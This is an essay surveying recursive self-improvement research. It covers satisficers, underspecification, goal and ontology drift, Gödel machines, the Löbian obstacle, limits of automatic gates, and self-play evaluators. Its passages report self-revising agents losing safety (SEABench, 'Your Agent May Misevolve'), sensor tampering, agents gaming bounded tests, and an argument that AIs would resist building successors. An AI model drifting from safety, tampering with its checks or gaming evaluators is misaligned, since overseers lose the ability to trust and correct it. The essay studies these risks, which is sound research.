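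Even a small yearly risk of destruction gives the AI a reason to leave early, and because drift is slow, that reason can be strong. One of Kruel's critics put the risk at 0.00001% a year and the value of being in Africa at 100 units. Waiting one year then lowers the expected value by only a hundred-thousandth of a unit. But if the drift takes 100 million years, the AI has about a 0.005% chance of surviving the wait, and the plan to wait is worth less than a hundredth of a unit. An AI that values later rewards less has even more reason to leave early. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a reward loses half its value in about 70 years.

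Another critic thought that an infinitely patient AI would act anyway. It would first make sure that it and Africa continued to exist, perhaps by building defences against meteorites, and only then travel.

Kruel answered that this reasoning applies only to a full expected-utility maximiser with goals detailed enough to support such calculations, and he expected less sophisticated AIs to arrive first. His answer has some force, because the argument from risk assumes that the AI maximises its chance of reaching Africa. If its goal required only a 90% chance, it could wait about a million years at the same annual risk.

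A *satisficer* is an agent that is content once its expected score reaches a set level, whereas a *maximiser* always takes the option with the highest expected score. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, even though satisficers sound safer and slower. His example is a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine expected paperclips, so a 90% chance of having made ten is enough. It could work out a plan to reach the target. But if it can modify itself, rewriting itself as a maximiser may be simpler, and a maximiser can expect at least as many paperclips as a satisficer can.

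A reader supplied a case where a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns them down she gets ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would turn down the nine and get ten, so she would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She therefore has to become a maximiser to meet her target.

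Other readers objected that the result depends on where the cap goes. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips has an expected value of ten, so it satisfies an agent that wants an expected value of nine. An agent that counts no paperclips beyond the ninth would value the same gamble at nine millionths of a paperclip and turn it down. An agent that scores nothing for making 11 or more has a good reason not to become a maximiser. Armstrong accepted that the last two kinds of agent behave differently, but regarded them as maximisers already, with a limit built into what they maximise.

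A satisficer might also leave itself unchanged and build a maximiser to gather resources for it. The maximiser would then carry on unsupervised after the satisficer's goal was met.

Armstrong wrote in 2015 that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. If an agent can meet its target by pressing a button within a minute, it can simply press the button. It can also first rewrite itself to pursue an unrelated goal that still involves pressing the button, or write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction and ask the readers for advice on pressing it. The target permits all of these. A threshold therefore does little to limit self-improvement, since a successor that far exceeds it is as acceptable as one that just reaches it. *Aspiration-Based, Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* describes algorithms that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to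 a target, so that overshooting counts as a miss. This rules out plans that far exceed the target, but two very different plans can still meet it exactly.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

A similar problem arises in machine learning, even when a system aims for the highest possible score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Those models can behave very differently in other settings, and nothing in the process favors the one that people want.

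Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early data can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β or *D* separately. Suppose one model has β = 0.3 per day and *D* = 10 days, and another has β = 0.7 per day and *D* = 2 days. Both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, the first model has 30% of the population infected at once, and the second has less than 5%. An evaluator with only the early data would have to rate the two models equally, but could distinguish them with data on how long patients stay infectious.

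D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. The copies scored 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large, and a copy's standard score was a poor predictor of its score on these images. So if a self-improving system chose among the 50 copies by their standard test scores, how well its choice classified pixelated images would be more or less random.

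Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) later found the same thing in medicine, where the choice between tied models can decide a patient's treatment. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, they trained 1,500 models to read scans and other medical images. In the main experiments, all but two of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate one of their kind. Yet equally good models disagreed on anywhere from 1.2% of cases, for one set of blood-cell models, to 50%, for one set of breast-ultrasound models.

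Language models can tie in this way too. On a medical benchmark discussed in *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), the older model Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% regardless of the prompt's wording, but changing the wording changed its answer on about 60% of the items. Llama3-8B-Instruct had a similar score, but its answers varied much less with the wording, a difference that can't be seen by comparing scores.

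It is less clear whether the ties disappear as models get better. Lockfisch and colleagues found that disagreement between models fell when extra size made them more accurate, and hardly changed when it didn't. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions grew more alike, then diverged. Later in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, while the smaller models' never did. However, D'Amour and colleagues still found large hidden differences in a bigger image classifier that scored 86.2%. Higher accuracy leaves less room for disagreement on the test, since two models that are always right must agree, but it doesn't guarantee agreement in situations the test leaves out.

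### How far a free property can drift

One arbitrary choice between tied successors may do little harm, but a self-improving system makes such choices repeatedly. Suppose its goal doesn't specify how cautious it should be, and each new version is equally likely to be one step more cautious or one step less. The average change is zero, but individual runs wander. Their typical (root mean square) distance from the start after *n* rounds is √*n* steps, which is 10 steps after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000. After 100 rounds, a little over a third of runs are at least 10 steps away. The evaluator's score can rise steadily throughout, because it doesn't include caution.

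This is the mild case, since it assumes that the free property is unrelated to the one the system is improving. If 60% of the steps reduce caution, perhaps because checking takes time, the average shift is 20 steps after 100 rounds and 2,000 after 10,000.

Recent experiments look more like the lopsided case. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let AI assistants revise their own instructions, memory procedures or tools while handling a fictional user's emails, finances and travel. The assistants received feedback on whether they had completed each task but never saw their separate safety scores. They went on to complete 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that had not revised themselves. The revised assistants also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the unrevised copies failed none. One assistant, for example, wrote a tool that hid sensitive details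 only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

The contrast between 43.9% and zero exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which only the revised assistant would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks, the revised assistants failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unrevised ones 833 times (24%). The difference is still clear, though this larger set also came from a search for failures.

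*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a bigger change in a coding agent that kept notes on strategies that had worked. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In models that trained themselves on problems they had made up, safety also tended to fall over 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps. Neither experiment rewarded the systems for being unsafe, so leaving safety out of the goal was enough to make them less safe.

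Adding the missing property to the goal would stop this drift, but under a strict rule every added requirement gives candidates another way to fail. In the independent model, each added requirement halves the number of candidates that pass.

### When the system rewrites its own goal

The goal itself can drift if the system is free to revise it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has asked when such revisions would settle down. He considers a goal with two parts: do something beneficial, and replace this goal with an improved version that keeps its spirit. The improved version contains the same instruction, which produces a sequence of goals *G*, *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on. Goertzel suggests that the sequence may approach a limit, a goal whose improved version is itself. To describe such a goal, he uses a variant of set theory that, unlike the ordinary kind, allows a set to contain itself. He tentatively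 concludes that goals far along the sequence may hardly change from one version to the next. But he knows of no reason why a sequence that starts from human-like goals couldn't change radically before then.

A goal won't necessarily settle down just because neighbouring versions are nearly identical. Suppose the first revision moves the goal by one unit. If each later revision moves it 90% as far as the one before, the total movement never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units, so the goal settles, though possibly a long way from where it started. If the revisions instead shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they eventually become tiny, but their sum has no limit. Such a goal can move 5.2 units in 100 revisions and 14.4 in a million, and it never has to stop.

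The answer also depends on how one measures the distance between two goals, and Goertzel admits that he doesn't know the right measure. He illustrates convergence with the Koch snowflake, a shape made by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to the edges of a triangle. Its area approaches 1.6 times that of the original triangle, but its perimeter grows by a third at every step, without limit. A goal that a system keeps revising could likewise look stable on one measure and not on another. Unless the system can prove that each new goal keeps what mattered in the old one, it has to rely on its current idea of the goal's "spirit", and that idea may be drifting too.

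### When the goal's terms stop referring to anything

A goal can become vague even if nobody rewrites it, because its terms depend on a picture of what the world contains, called an ontology, and a successor may have a different one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls it an ontological crisis when the old goal is no longer well defined in the new ontology. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If a successor switches to quantum physics, its model may not include atoms, and the agent can't tell which states of the new model are warm. Such a crisis can be resolved if someone finds a way to translate the goal, as physicists did when they carried temperature over into quantum theory.

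This is a problem for self-improvement, because a better model of the world is one of the main things a successor might offer. The pi goal is safe, since no discovery in physics changes the digits of pi. The paperclip goal is probably fairly safe, but it is harder to be sure about the goal of mathematical insight.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model to its new one. The agent looks for a map from the new model's states to the old model's, and a map back, so that each model can be used to predict what the other would predict. It then scores each new state by the value of the old states it corresponds to. He tried this on an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believed the corridor had four cells, then learned that it had five. The method matched the new right end with the old one, as most people would, and matched the new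 middle cell with roughly half the old second cell and half the old third.

The goal of standing at the right-hand end is easy to translate, but the goal of standing in the third cell from the left is harder. With four cells, that is also the second cell from the right. With five, the two descriptions refer to different cells. De Blanc's map gives full value to the second cell from the right and about half to the middle cell, which is third from the left. Both this choice and the opposite one are reasonable, and the original goal gives no basis for choosing between them. A goal that was perfectly precise in the old model therefore has two sharpenings in the new one.

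De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it needs too much computation for large ones. An agent could avoid needing such a method by defining its goal entirely in terms of its own sensor readings, which keep their meaning whatever the agent believes about physics. He rejects this because people want changes in the world outside the agent, and an agent that cares only about its readings may find it easier to tamper with its sensors than to make those changes.

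## Proving that a successor is better

A self-improving system could, in principle, prevent drift by refusing every change that it can't prove worthwhile. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that follows this rule when rewriting its own code. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. A Gödel machine can likewise prove things about its own code.

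### How a Gödel machine works

The machine begins with two programs running side by side. The problem solver acts in the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other program searches for proofs. A rewrite takes five steps.

1. Programmers express the goal as a utility function *u*. In the standard version, *u* is the total reward the machine can expect from the present moment until the end of its life.
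2. They add axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, the costs and rewards, and whatever they know about the environment, along with the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.
3. The proof searcher tries out programs that can each propose a rewrite and write a proof about it. They can lengthen a proof only with an axiom, a line that follows from earlier lines, or a fact read directly from the machine's memory, so an invalid line never gets in.
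4. The machine checks whether the proof ends in a "target theorem", which has the form *u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*).
5. If it does, and time *t* has not yet passed, the rewrite takes over. It may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher, though not the few parts that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

Suppose the pi program were a Gödel machine running at 1,000,000 digits per second, and its searcher found a multiplication routine that would make it 5% faster but take 10 seconds to install. By the formula used for the paperclip machine's redesign, switching produces more digits if the program has more than 210 seconds left to run. The machine only needs to prove which choice produces more digits, without calculating either total exactly.

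The machine also has to compare switching now with waiting. If it waits, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, and the right-hand side of the target theorem includes that possibility. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its utility function and consistent axioms, so it can't get stuck on a small improvement that rules out a large one. The pi program can probably meet the condition for switching now easily, because the new routine leaves the searcher intact and can still be replaced by a better one.

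A rewrite can change the utility function, but only if the machine proves that the change is better according to the old one. It therefore can't swap its goal for one that gives it enormous rewards for nothing. Goertzel's system, by contrast, has to judge for itself whether a revised goal keeps the spirit of the original.

### What the proof requires

The target theorem is an inequality between two values of *u*, so it can't be stated without a definite *u*. If "become a better mathematician" has ten precise versions, it has ten utility functions and ten possible target theorems. Programmers could choose one or require a proof under all ten, which is the strict rule again with a much harder test. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine must prove or disprove, as quickly as possible, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/*t*, where *t* is the time it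 takes. This mathematical goal is perfectly precise, but it doesn't reward the machine for considering whether a question is worth asking.

The goal can be one that nobody can measure before the successor is chosen, though. Schmidhuber points out that a machine can't test how a way of behaving turns out over its whole life, because a single test would take its whole life. A proof can replace the test. In principle, a Gödel machine could choose between two successors by the expected number of paperclips in the year 2500, even though no evaluator could count those paperclips now.

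To prove that a successor will do better over the next five centuries, a machine needs axioms about those centuries. For a program that computes digits of pi, a description of the computer is nearly enough. For a machine that makes paperclips, somebody would have to formalise the supply of steel and the behaviour of people who might object to losing it. Programmers can start from weaker assumptions, such as that the environment follows some computable rule, but then the machine can prove less. And if an axiom about the environment is false, the machine can make a disastrous rewrite even though its proof is valid.

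The search can also take impractically long. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to preset probabilities, and longer programs get less. If a program has probability *P* and would take *f* steps by itself, the search may need about *f*/*P* steps to finish running it. For a program 100 bits long, *P* could be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which multiplies the time by about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would then need about 40,000 years for each step of that program. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because its time grows no faster than necessary with the difficulty of the problem, but this definition of optimal leaves out constant factors like this one. He expects the machine to reduce the factor by rewriting its own searcher. The slow search still has to find the first such rewrite, unless programmers give the machine a good stock of theorems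 to start with.

Better theorem provers make it easier to search for a proof, but they don't supply the axioms. A modern AI is a neural network with billions of weights, and its environment includes whatever people ask it to do. Nobody knows a set of axioms for proving that one set of weights writes better code than another. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system named after the Gödel machine, runs benchmark tests on its successors instead of requiring a proof.

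A Gödel machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove. Schmidhuber was not much troubled by this, because people can't prove them either. But people often adopt unproven improvements by trying them and seeing what happens.

### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem also covers all later rewrites, because the expected utility of switching includes everything that follows from the switch. Such a proof seems unproblematic for a faster multiplication routine. It is harder when the successor will find new proofs and act on them, because the current version must then reach a conclusion about proofs it has never seen.

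Suppose a parent AI and the child it might build both use the proof system *T*, and each acts only if *T* proves that the action is safe. The parent tries to approve the child as follows.

1. It reads the child's code and proves that the child will act only when *T* proves the action safe.
2. It now needs to conclude that the child's actions really will be safe.
3. For that it needs the principle "if *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe", and it has to prove this principle using *T*.
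4. By a theorem of the mathematician Martin Löb, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ itself.
5. So the parent has to prove the safety of the child's possible actions one by one, and a parent that can do this has little use for a cleverer child.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle, and the proof of Löb's theorem is short. Let *L* be a sentence equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then φ" (Gödel's methods provide such sentences). If *T* proves *L*, it also proves that it does, and combining the two gives a proof of φ. Now suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Then *T* can prove "if *T* proves *L*, then φ", which is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L* and therefore φ. A system that could prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" about itself for every φ could therefore prove anything, including 0 = 1.

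None of this gives people a reason to doubt *T*. Engineers who trust *T* can install a fixed proof checker and require a proof for every rewrite, so the parent never has to prove that the child's reasoning is sound in general. But the system can then never replace the checker or its logic with something more powerful.

The parent could also give the child a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But if the first AI has 100 levels of strength to spare, its descendants use them up in 100 generations. They also get worse at mathematics with each generation. For example, in a game about cutting the heads off a regrowing hydra, the player always wins in the end. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for a hydra of any particular height, but only a stronger system can prove it for all heights at once.

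Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff addressed this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", named for the way each agent approves a successor like itself, as a tile repeats across a floor. They found two technical ways past the obstacle. One uses an endless series of proof systems. An agent reasoning in one system can trust proofs made in the next, and an added condition prevents it from deriving trust in its own system. In the natural version, the first system also proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which few mathematicians believe. The other gives the agent a number *k* whose value it can't work out. As long as *k* is above zero, the agent may trust its successor's proofs, with *k* reduced by one. People outside the system can make *k* as large as they like, so the chain can run for any finite number of generations, but it is unclear what *k* would mean to the agent.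 Both constructions keep successors from getting weaker without limit, but neither is a plausible design for a real AI.

Probabilistic reasoning looks more promising. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that assign probabilities instead of proving things outright, but he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results of that kind for agents that use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. If an agent chooses its entire policy in one calculation, and its rewards depend only on how it behaves, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper acknowledges that this result is almost automatic, because the agent makes no later decision that it would have to trust.

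Demski and colleagues also treat the more realistic case of an agent that decides one action at a time, but this requires much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* loosens the second assumption and finds that an error in the estimate carries over to the result without growing. The agent still needs to learn enough for the error to shrink towards zero.

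Even a complete theorem of this kind would leave much of the problem unsolved. The agents in *Understanding Trust* already choose the available action they estimate to be best, so the theorems show why they would not modify themselves, but a self-improving system has to recognise when a change would make it better.

### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Automatic tests other than proof also have limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate, a program that receives the current version *p* and a candidate *q*, and always stops with a decision to accept or reject *q*. They prove that if candidates can be arbitrary programs, every gate will reject at least one real improvement or accept at least one candidate that isn't an improvement.

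The goal in their proof is very precise. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose a perfect gate exists and the current version *p* outputs 0, so it scores 0. A candidate *q* does the following.

1. It runs the gate on the pair *p* and *q*.
2. If the gate accepts *q*, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects *q*, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*, so the gate was wrong to accept it. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is better than *p*, so the gate was wrong to reject it. The gate is wrong in both cases, so it isn't perfect.

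Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computability, guarantees that a program can use its own complete description, so *q* can run a test on itself without circularity. *q* always produces an output because the gate always stops. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided that some program can score higher than another.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide every case of a nontrivial question about what other programs do. They then rule out several ways around it. A gate that only has to find *some* improvement on a list whenever there is one still fails, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The list might contain a single new candidate followed by endless copies of *p*, and that candidate could output 0 if the gate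 picks it and 1 if it doesn't. A gate that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time also fails, because a deterministic program could work through every sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the candidate that defeats it harder to write, but that candidate still exists, and a system that sees enough accept and reject decisions can learn to predict them.

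A gate that avoids only one kind of mistake is easy to build. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad successor. A Gödel machine does better because it accepts any successor it can prove is an improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. In their example, proving that *q* beats *p* requires proving that *p* scores 0, which may be impossible if *p* scores 0 because it runs forever.

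### What bounded tests can and can't guarantee

The guarantees hold again if engineers limit both the tests and the number of proposals. Suppose a gate gives each candidate ten minutes to produce the right output, tests at most 1,000 candidates, and limits the time for generating each one. It can then try them all. It will accept only a candidate that does better than the current version within ten minutes, and it will always find one if the 1,000 include one. The trick from the proof no longer works, because a full search could take the gate about a week, and a candidate that tried to run the gate inside itself would reach its own ten-minute limit and score 0.

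But this guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, which may differ from the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of successors in which the score within the limit rises every round while the true score falls. For example, a system might solve ten problems correctly, but always just after the limit. In each round, the successor solves one more problem within the limit but gives a wrong answer to another that its predecessor got right.

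| Round | Quick and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Score within the limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate applies its standard correctly, and no candidate tries to fool it. Yet after five rounds the system has lost half its ability, even though its bounded score has only improved.

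The impossibility theorem rules out a gate that works for every conceivable program. Real development loops have time limits and finite lists of candidates, so the theorem matters less in practice than it might appear to. It doesn't show that self-improvement is impossible or that a particular test suite is bad. A gate that relies on a person's judgment also falls outside the theorem, because a person isn't a program that always stops with an answer, though people aren't guaranteed to be right either.

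The drift in the table could more plausibly happen in a real loop, since it needs only a time limit and a change that trades thoroughness for speed. However, Moser and colleagues built the series by hand, so it shows that such drift is possible but not how common it is. They suggest keeping the quick test for each round and occasionally repeating it with a longer limit. In the example, a slightly longer limit would reveal the fall from ten to five. How fast the gap could grow if the system learned the schedule of the longer tests remains an open question.

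Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies a similar argument to artificial general intelligence. He proves that no computable procedure, including one the AI runs on itself, can certify general intelligence without ever making a mistake, and he concludes that self-improvement schemes relying on such certificates are ill-posed. That seems right, but few self-improvement loops need such a certificate. The pi program can get faster, and a system can adopt whatever does best on a fixed set of tasks, without certifying general intelligence. Majumdar's more relevant point here is that "general" has no definite meaning until somebody says which tasks count and how often each comes up, much as the ranking by prediction error depended on the mixture of weather and code.

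### Whether an AI would want a successor it can't verify

If an AI can't establish what its successor will do, perhaps it shouldn't build one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI. Salib imagines a paperclip maker, AI1, that could build a more capable AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a copy of its objective, and that objective counts only the clips each machine makes itself, AI2 becomes a stronger rival for the same steel.

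Suppose instead that the two AIs share a single objective, so that a clip made by either counts for both. Salib argues that this isn't enough, because training an AI on an objective doesn't guarantee that the AI will care about it. AI1 might have earned its rewards by bending wire and come to value bending for its own sake, while AI2 might discover that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and come to value casting. AI2 then makes more paperclips, but by AI1's standards it is a disaster. Researchers saw something similar on a small scale when they trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were useless. AI1 also can't simply copy its real goal into AI2, because that goal is spread across billions of weights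 that nobody, including AI1, knows how to read.

Salib thinks that noticing the danger of self-improvement is easiest for an AI, improving AI is harder, and making the improved AI share its goals is hardest. If AIs gain the three abilities in that order, they will reach a point where they could improve themselves but prefer to wait. He predicts that progress will level off once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

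Claude has kept getting better at speeding up training code for Anthropic, with no sign of reluctance. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because Anthropic decides whether to build the next Claude. But it does suggest that an AI's preferences may not matter much while people run the self-improvement loop.

Readers of the essay also objected that many improvements, such as faster chips or more memory, don't obviously affect an AI's goals. Salib answered that such changes are less likely to transform what an AI can do, and that a very large gain in speed might still alter its priorities. Another objection was that an AI that expects people to replace it soon might accept a successor that shares most of its goals, since the replacement people choose might share none of them.

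Another reader thought that the barrier would hold back the wrong AIs. The simpler an AI's goal, the easier it should be to verify that a successor still has it, so a paperclip maximiser could go ahead while an AI with something like human values held back. This is convincing for a Gödel machine, whose goal is an explicit formula that it can copy exactly. It is less convincing for a neural network, where even a goal that people can describe in two words may be hard to find in the weights. The pi program has the least to prove, because it only has to show that a new routine multiplies correctly and runs faster. An AI whose goal was to become a better mathematician would also have to check that its successor had the same taste in questions, which it may be unable to write down.

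## Testing and judging successors when proof is out of reach

A system that can't prove its successor is better has to test the successor or ask for an opinion on it. Nearly every self-improvement loop built so far works this way. The results range from a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human to language models that trained themselves until they got almost every answer wrong. The evaluator seems to account for much of the difference.

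### The verification hierarchy

Chen and colleagues sort evaluators into four levels, from the most reliable to the least.

1. *Formal verifiers*, such as proof checkers, accept only what follows from fixed rules. A loop can search for proofs against one indefinitely without accepting a false proof.
2. *Execution and tests* come next. A program runs or crashes, and it passes its tests or fails them, but it can pass every test and still be wrong.
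3. *Learned judges* are models that people train or prompt to score work. They can't reliably judge work beyond their own competence, and a system that optimises against one can end up exploiting its mistakes.
4. *Intrinsic signals* come from the model itself, such as its confidence in an answer or the agreement among several of its attempts. They are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

Later levels are less reliable but cover a wider range of tasks. A proof checker can't judge a short story, for example, but a model can produce a confidence estimate on any task.

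Chen and colleagues found that systems with more reliable evaluators generally showed stronger self-improvement. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. They did not put the gains from different papers on a common scale, so their hierarchy of evaluators can't predict how much a better evaluator would add. The hierarchy also doesn't address whether the target is worth pursuing. A proof checker, for example, will certify any valid proof, whether or not the theorem is important.

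### Two kinds of mistake

Evaluators within a level still differ in how often they are wrong, and in which direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an imperfect evaluator by its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects.

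Suppose a system proposes 1,000 successors, of which 100 are real improvements. Its test has a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The test passes 80 of the improvements and 45 of the other 900 successors, so 64% of the successors it passes are improvements. Later the easy gains run out, and only 10 proposals in 1,000 are improvements. The same test now passes 8 improvements and about 50 other successors, so only 14% of those it passes are improvements. A test that was good enough early on can therefore pass mostly successors that aren't improvements later, even though its error rates haven't changed.

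Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise that 14% to about 45%, while cutting the false-negative rate to zero would raise it only to 17%. False positives are therefore usually the more serious problem for a loop that adopts whatever passes.

Marking wrong answers correct also does more damage in training than marking correct answers wrong. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards. With the total amount of error held constant, the model ended up worse when a larger share of the errors were wrong answers marked correct.

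### Games and programs

The rules of chess provide an evaluator that never makes either kind of mistake about who won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with random moves and no knowledge of chess except the rules. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and a search used those estimates to look further ahead. The program played complete games against itself and trained the network on the results. Within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It beat the strongest existing program in each game, including the chess engine Stockfish.

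Kruel had asked at what level of general intelligence a chess program would start improving its own chess. AlphaZero did so with no general intelligence. Its designers had given it a procedure that ordinary chess programs lacked, for turning wins and losses into changes to its network. By Yudkowsky's distinction this is weak self-improvement, because getting better at chess did not make AlphaZero better at training networks.

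AlphaZero improved very fast, but its scope was narrow. The same design learned chess, shogi and Go, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Winning at chess is a precise goal, and it provides no information about anything else.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve extended automatic scoring from games to programs. In both, a language model writes candidate programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the model builds new candidates from the best ones. FunSearch, published in *Nature*, worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. Finding a large set is hard, but a computer can quickly count the points in a proposed set and check that no three lie on a line. FunSearch found larger sets than any previously known.

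AlphaEvolve is more relevant to recursive self-improvement, because Google used some of its discoveries to improve its own AI infrastructure. Chen and colleagues list faster routines for multiplying matrices, better scheduling in data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips, and call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output feeding into AI development. People chose these jobs and wrote the scoring code. As with the pi program, a successor in each job has to give the same results using less time or hardware.

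Some of the improvement comes from the search around the model. Chen and colleagues describe LEVI, a later system whose better search methods could make up for a smaller language model. Automatic scoring doesn't guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues also report experiments by Jianzhe Lin in which models trained on programming tasks improved and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes until they produced almost no correct programs, even though real tests had graded every answer.

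### Language models that set their own problems

AlphaZero could generate its own games because every legal game of chess has a definite result. A language model that writes its own exercises may write some that have no definite answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects training. A single model acted as proposer, writing a short Python program and an input, and as solver, predicting what the program would print. The proposer received a higher reward for problems that the solver got wrong.

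The researchers varied two things separately. The first was a gate that ran each program twice and admitted it to the training pool only if it worked and printed the same output both times. The second was the solver's reward, which was based either on the program's real output or on how many of the solver's 16 attempts agreed. They repeated the experiment in a tiny arithmetic language in which an expression always gives the same result. The table shows the share of test problems the solver got right after training.

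| Solver's reward | Python, with gate | Python, no gate | Arithmetic, with gate | Arithmetic, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 71% | under 1% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Agreement among its own attempts | 67% | under 1% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python problems and 53% on the arithmetic ones.

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. Without it, the proposer increasingly proposed programs whose output depended on random ordering or on how the computer displayed decimals. These programs have no single right answer, so the solver couldn't learn even from a reward based on the real output. In the arithmetic language, where results are always definite, a solver rewarded for real output stayed near its starting level without the gate, while one rewarded for agreement got much worse.

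A strict gate was enough to prevent collapse with every reward that Pu and colleagues tried, although Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that self-play collapses when either the gate or the reward fails. But the gate works by running the program, so even the loops rewarded for agreement had an outside check. The check controlled what they could train on instead of how they were graded.

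Improving only one part of the loop could speed up the collapse. This happened when the proposer had access to the real outputs but there was no gate and the solver was rewarded for agreement. The proposer wrote cleaner problems, which were the easiest for the solver to agree on, whether or not its answers were correct.

Pu and colleagues then made the gate admit a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. When that share was 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the share was 20%, but it fell to 0.4% when the share was 40%. The failure didn't show in the average score on a broader set of tests, which was still slightly above its starting value.

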